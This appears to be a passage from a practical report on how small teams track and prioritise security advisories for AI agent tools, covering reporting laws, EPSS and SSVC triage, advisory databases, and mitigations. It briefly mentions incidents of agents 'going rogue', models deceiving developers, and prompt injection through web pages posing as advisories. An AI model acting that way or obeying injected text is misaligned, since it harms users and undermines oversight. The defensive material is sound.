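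Trackers that depend on the press can't list an incident before it is reported, so none of them could have listed the Medicare breach before 24 September, more than three months after it happened. They can also count the same events differently. News outlets each covered OpenAI's first six cases in a single story, such as Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). A tracker that groups articles by event might therefore record one incident where OpenAI recorded six. Conversely, the two dates for the Medicare breach could lead a tracker to record it twice.

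### Reports that go to authorities

Some incidents must be reported to a government, and the public may learn of them much later or never. Three laws are most relevant to agents and the companies behind them.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting in a product, and severe incidents affecting its security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | National response team and ENISA | Reporting duty applies since 11 September 2026 |
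| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents at large developers of such models | 72 hours | State government | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act avoids CVE's problem with malicious releases because its definition of a severe incident includes one that puts malicious code into a product or its users' systems, whether or not the product had a flaw. If the act applied to a company in LiteLLM's position, the company would have had until about 13:00 UTC on 22 October to send its first warning. The act might not apply, because it treats open-source software differently depending on whether the supplier makes money from it, but LiteLLM's paying enterprise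 customers make it more likely that it does. Manufacturers must inform affected users as well as the authorities.

The two American laws address danger from the AI model and set a high threshold. California's definition covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, harm on a catastrophic scale, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. An agent reading some files on a statistics website probably doesn't qualify. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty under the act to warn a foreign agency.

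SB 53 also exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary, so the public should learn roughly how many incidents occurred, but not which companies or systems were involved. Australia has no equivalent law for AI developers. The Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for one, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

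## How practitioners keep current

A team deciding whether to update its agents this week has to collect public notices itself, from several places, because reports that go only to regulators don't help it. Researchers have asked security staff and developers how they do this for ordinary software, but none of the studies measured where people learn about flaws in agents.

### Where people learn about flaws

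*From Chaos to Consistency* (Wunder, Aurich and Benenson, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence, from a survey of 197 people who handle security advisories at work, about half of them in Germany. Only 12 per cent relied on a single channel. Most used two or three, usually email, websites and colleagues, and the average respondent subscribed to 12 mailing lists or similar services.

Many respondents often received advisories for products they didn't have, but they generally didn't think they were missing important ones. Their confidence is weak evidence, since people rarely find out about a notice that never reached them. Matching an advisory to their own systems was harder, and 43 per cent found it complicated while 24 per cent found it easy. One interviewee gave the example of a supplier that lists a product as "S7-1511" while the customer's inventory has only the name of the product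 family. OpenClaw advisories are hard to match for the same reason, because the software has gone by three names.

Developers rely more on automatic alerts. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among ten practitioners from eight companies. Their teams mainly used Dependabot, which flagged problems after developers had already chosen a component, and the practitioners complained of too many alerts. They also looked for signs of risk that CVE records don't cover, such as an inactive maintainer, and worried about MCP servers on developers' machines. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that companies at an earlier meeting in the series named OSV, GitHub's advisory database, KEV and the commercial database VulnDB as their feeds. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) found that people paid to test systems by attacking them combined many sources but depended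 most on Twitter/X.

Some flaws never reach any of these feeds. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports how developers said they respond to a flaw in their own package. Publishing an advisory made up only 7 per cent of the answers, while releasing a fix immediately made up 23 per cent.

*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviews 57 studies of practitioners from 2010 to 2025. Practitioners had to piece together evidence from scanners, issue trackers and outside advisories, and some advisories appeared long after the fix. In several large organisations, nobody was sure who had to act.

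*Beyond the Protocol* (2025), the nearest study of agent software, examines people's awareness of MCP's dangers. Participants mostly thought about familiar risks, such as how a program stores data, and were generally unfamiliar with attacks specific to agents. Even so, 45 per cent were willing to let agents with MCP handle sensitive material such as personal notes and code.

### The inventory

The steps below are a reasoned suggestion, because none of these studies tested a routine for monitoring agents. Suppose a team of eight people uses five agent products. The team starts by listing the products and where news of a flaw in each would probably appear first.

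| Product | Use | What to record besides the version | Likeliest first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Customer chatbot on the internet | PyPI package or Docker image; whether automatic login is on | The project's GitHub advisories, or the finder's site |
| OpenClaw | Two laptops, taking instructions through Telegram | Former names, Clawdbot and Moltbot; connected services | The project's own advisory page |
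| Claude Code | Writing code, and reviewing it in GitHub jobs | Any pinned version | Anthropic's advisories, or researchers' posts |
| mcp-server-git | Gives Claude Code access to Git | Package name and source repository | GitHub advisories for the MCP servers project |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Searching company mail and files | Dates of use; which data it can read; how long logs last | Microsoft's list of updates |

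Every plugin and MCP server needs its own row because it may have a different maintainer. The team also records in each row who is responsible for the product, which passwords and keys it holds, and whether it reads text from strangers.

Langflow also installs many other packages, any of which could have a flaw. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists such components. Practitioners in the sources Kholoosi and colleagues used said these lists are often incomplete, and most companies at the 2024 summit said vendors supplied them only on request. A small team can export a list of installed packages instead.

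### Following a notice to its source

Someone on the team looks up each package in OSV once a week, or daily for internet-facing software. A query takes the registry, package name and installed version and returns matching advisories, including those for malicious packages. The team should repeat the query for any former package name.

An empty result may only mean that the advisory is still waiting for GitHub's review, so the team should also check each project's own advisory page and subscribe to its releases. Release notes sometimes reveal a fix that has no advisory. In May 2026, a post on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software, relayed figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but only 88 of those had a CVE ID or a GHSA.

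The post also shows why primary pages matter. The dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities as "disclosed" by Anthropic, which sounds as if the details were public. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle, who wrote the post, pointed out that a chart further down the page defines the term as "reported to maintainers", a distinction a news story could easily lose.

Before acting on a secondary report, the team should find the maintainer's advisory or the researcher's own account and check the product, the affected versions and the fix. If it can't find either, it should put the report on a list to check again later. Two or three extra sources are probably enough for a small team, such as Embrace The Red for coding agents and oss-security for open-source software, because more would mostly repeat the same reports.

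The team can remove repeats by matching identifiers. OSV lists a flaw's other names under "aliases", and many CVE records name the matching GHSA. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that the record for CVE-2026-34388, a flaw in the device-management program Fleet, gives GHSA-w254-4hp5-7cvv as its source. Keeping one row per flaw, with all its identifiers, prevents double work. Flaws that OSV lists only as "related" should stay in separate rows because they may need separate fixes.

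### Estimating the chance of attack

FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, forecast about 66,000 CVEs for 2026 in its mid-year update, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. By the end of October there were already nearly 90,000. Filtering by severity doesn't shorten the list much. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean fixing over half of all published flaws.

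EPSS (the Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates daily, and Empirical Security trains the model. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of the data behind the estimates, including the flaw's age, the words in its description, online mentions and published attack code. The estimates don't account for how much damage an attack would do or how well a company has protected itself. EPSS also can't score a flaw that has no CVE ID.

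GitHub (2024) shows EPSS scores in its advisory database, next to a percentile that is easy to misread. A flaw at the 95th percentile scores higher than 95 per cent of other flaws, but its chance of being exploited may still be low.

A low monthly chance can also add up. If the 30-day chance p stayed constant, the chance over a year would be

1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, to a year by assuming that the score stays constant. It calls this assumption naive because scores change. For CVE-2026-5027, the Langflow flaw with an EPSS score of about 5 per cent in October, the method gives a 46 per cent chance of exploitation within a year.

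In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well EPSS and CVSS scores pick out flaws that attackers later use. They reconstructed each CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5 per cent by each score. They counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days.

| CVEs published | Later added to KEV | In the EPSS selection | In the CVSS selection | In neither |
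|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because so many flaws have the same score. Of the 1,919 flaws in its selection, the researchers picked 1,678 by publication date from a larger group tied at 9.8. Even the best possible picks from that group would have raised the number of KEV flaws found to only nine. The 2026 result rests on 11 flaws, and a different way of breaking ties could have reversed it. More than half of the flaws that reached KEV were in neither selection, so a team that looked only at high scores would have missed most of them.

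The test used version 4 of EPSS. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security reports a 23 per cent improvement on its own measure, from 0.514 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect.

Scores also need rechecking. CVE-2025-68613 is a flaw in n8n, a program for building automated workflows and agents. Its EPSS score was 3.5 per cent a week after publication and 64 per cent at 30 days. CISA added the flaw to KEV 52 days later. A team that checked the score only in the first week could easily have given the flaw low priority.

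### A decision tree for deadlines

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a few questions to reach a decision instead of a score. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes the version that accompanies CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies. CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar measures, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

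The decision tree sorts flaws by whether they are in KEV, whether strangers can reach the product over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give them partial or total control of the software. *Policy Pulse* (2026) names CISA's Vulnrichment program as the source of data for the directive, but each organisation has to judge its own exposure.

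| Exposed? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

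The tree needs adjusting for agents. OpenClaw on a laptop might count as unexposed because strangers can't connect to it, but they can still send it text to read. The team should treat any agent that reads outside material as exposed.

The tree also doesn't account for what the agent can access. Partial control of an agent that holds the company's cloud keys could do more harm than total control of one that holds no credentials. A simple correction is to use the next shorter deadline for any agent with valuable credentials or permission to send or delete data.

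Finally, the team should treat good evidence of attacks, whatever its source, the same way it treats a KEV listing. VulnCheck has watched an intruder use CVE-2026-5027, but CISA hasn't listed the flaw, so following the tree as written would never lead a Langflow owner to check for a break-in.

### From 347 advisories to four actions

Safety counted 347 advisories for AI tools on PyPI in half a year, or about 13 a week. The team can reduce that number before reading any of them.

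| Stage | Advisories a week | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tools on PyPI | 13 | The 347 arrive evenly over 26 weeks |
| Without PraisonAI | 9 | The team doesn't use it; it had 120 of the 347 |
| Langflow and mcp-server-git only | 2 | They account for just under a quarter of the rest |
| Needing action before the next routine update | 1 | The other flaw is in a Langflow feature the team has turned off |

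The other three products aren't on PyPI, so the count of 347 doesn't include their flaws. In this hypothetical week, OpenClaw publishes 40 advisories, its average pace from February to mid-May, and its latest release fixes all the flaws in them. There is also one advisory for Claude Code and one notice from Microsoft about Copilot. None of the flaws is in KEV, and nobody has reported attacks.

The team then has four things to do:

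- **Langflow:** strangers can reach the chatbot, automate the attack and take full control. The team has three days to update, and restricts access to the faulty function until then.
- **OpenClaw:** one update deals with all 40 advisories. The worst flaw gives total control, but attackers can't automate it, so the tree allows 14 days. The agent holds mailbox passwords, which shortens this to three.
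- **Claude Code:** a stranger's pull request could give partial control, and attackers can't automate this. The tree allows 60 days, shortened to 14 because the GitHub job holds keys. Someone has to change the pinned version by hand.
- **Copilot:** there is nothing to install. The team searches its logs for the dates of exposure and reconsiders which files Copilot can read.

At five minutes each, reading all 55 notices would take more than four and a half hours. Filtering by package and treating OpenClaw's advisories as one update leaves five items, which would take about 25 minutes.

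The weakest assumption is the share for Langflow and mcp-server-git. It is a guess, and the team could replace it with a count from OSV. The estimate also assumes that advisories arrive evenly, which is unrealistic. At least 85 advisories for AI tools came out in June, or about 20 a week, and 38 of them came out on one day. If the team used PraisonAI, it would have had nearly five more advisories to consider in an average week. About one in five of the AI advisories had no CVE ID, so a team that filtered by CVE could have missed the urgent one.

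Installing every release immediately is risky because a new version may be malicious. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that half of organisations adopt new library versions within 24 hours, although the median dependency is 278 days out of date. Waiting a few days before a routine update would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM release, but attackers have targeted Langflow within a day of an advisory. The team could delay routine updates but install security fixes for exposed products as soon as it has checked that the maintainers' advisory names the new version.

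### GCVE and the EU Vulnerability Database

A team that doesn't want to depend on CVE can use other databases. VulnDB has more than 116,000 flaws without CVE IDs, according to *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026), which began as a draft for a report by Flashpoint, the company that sells VulnDB. VulnDB may be too expensive for a team of eight, but GCVE and the EU Vulnerability Database are free.

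Organisations that issue GCVE identifiers publish from their own systems, without waiting for a central program. GCVE (2026) lists seven that joined between June and August, including the Linux company SUSE and the mail-server project Exim, but none of the agent projects described above. For now, GCVE is useful to agent users mainly for what it adds to existing records.

One addition is a common format for claims that attackers have exploited a flaw. Each claim includes its source and can also include the evidence and the degree of confidence. Several lists can then coexist, so readers can learn what others have seen of CVE-2026-5027 even though CISA has said nothing about it. A related format for "sightings" covers single observations, such as a published demonstration or a patch that didn't work.

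GCVE also runs a public catalogue that links CPE product names to package names, and anyone can propose corrections. This could help with projects like OpenClaw, whose records use several names. A draft proposal would let people publish corrections to a CVE record under a separate identifier, without presenting them as the original author's. If this had been possible in 2025, someone could have published a correction adding VS Code to the Copilot record that listed only Visual Studio.

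ENISA opened the EU Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires. It gives each entry an EUVD number alongside any CVE ID, and has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and flaws whose disclosure European response teams coordinated. Much of its content comes from CVE records, so it won't fill most of the gaps in CVE coverage of agent software. It may become more useful under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires ENISA, if the manufacturer agrees, to add exploited flaws that the manufacturer has reported once they are public and have a fix.

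Both databases add duplicates and conflicting claims, so a small team might use them to check flaws it already knows about rather than read them every week.

### AI summaries of advisories

Language models can shorten the weekly reading, but they can also make up details. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE IDs and 100 fake ones and asked it to describe each flaw from the ID alone. One evaluator found 96 of the descriptions for real IDs and 97 of those for fake IDs credible, meaning that a reader might believe them.

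How credible a description looked was a poor guide to its accuracy. Of the 100 descriptions ChatGPT wrote for real IDs, 95 were completely different from the actual advisory. It did not identify any of the fake IDs as fake. Given the text of real advisories and asked for the CVE ID, it got 94 of 100 right. At that error rate, a weekly digest of 13 advisories would have at least one wrong ID more than half the time.

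The researchers ran the test between April and June 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. The test also measured ChatGPT's recall, whereas many current tools fetch the advisory before summarising it. The result is still a good reason never to ask a model about a CVE ID without giving it the record.

Fetching the page doesn't help when the page is wrong. The NVD's page, for example, was wrong about which Langflow version had the fix. A useful digest therefore links each item to its primary page, and a person checks the affected and fixed versions there before the team acts.

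According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79 per cent of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. *AgenticVM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which a group of agents finds, ranks and reports flaws using the NVD and the EU database, with people overseeing them.

An agent that reads advisories is also open to prompt injection, since anyone can publish a web page that looks like an advisory. The agent needs access to public pages and somewhere to write its digest, but not the team's passwords or permission to install updates. GCVE has guidance for labelling AI-assisted text in vulnerability records with the model used and whether a person reviewed the text. These labels would help readers decide what to check first.

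### When there is no patch or no record

Sometimes a flaw has a CVE ID but no record. Empirical Security (2026) counted at least 1,983 such IDs on 5 October, some for flaws with a published exploit. A tool that reads only CVE records won't show these flaws, so the team should work from the advisory. Anyone can report a missing record through the form described in MITRE's *RBP Reporting* by giving the ID and the page that uses it. If a flaw has no ID, the team can ask the maintainers or another CNA for one, but it should protect itself without waiting for the ID.

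When there is no fix, the team can still reduce what an attacker would gain. For an agent that reads text from strangers, this means removing tools it doesn't need, requiring a person to approve commands and outgoing messages, and limiting the sites it can contact. A server like Langflow should come off the public internet or sit behind a separate login. With a hosted assistant, the customer may be able to disconnect the mailbox or limit which files the assistant can search.

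If an attacker could have read any passwords or keys, the team should replace them from a clean computer, because malware on the affected one could steal the replacements. The team also has to cancel the old keys, which LiteLLM failed to do, and test that they no longer work.

Some agents need dangerous access to do their job, such as being able to both read strangers' messages and run commands. If the vendor has no date for a fix, the safer choice is to switch such an agent off. On a computer the team controls, this includes stopping scheduled jobs and background services, since closing a chat window may leave the agent running. The team should keep the logs, note which version it stopped using, and set a date to check for a fix.
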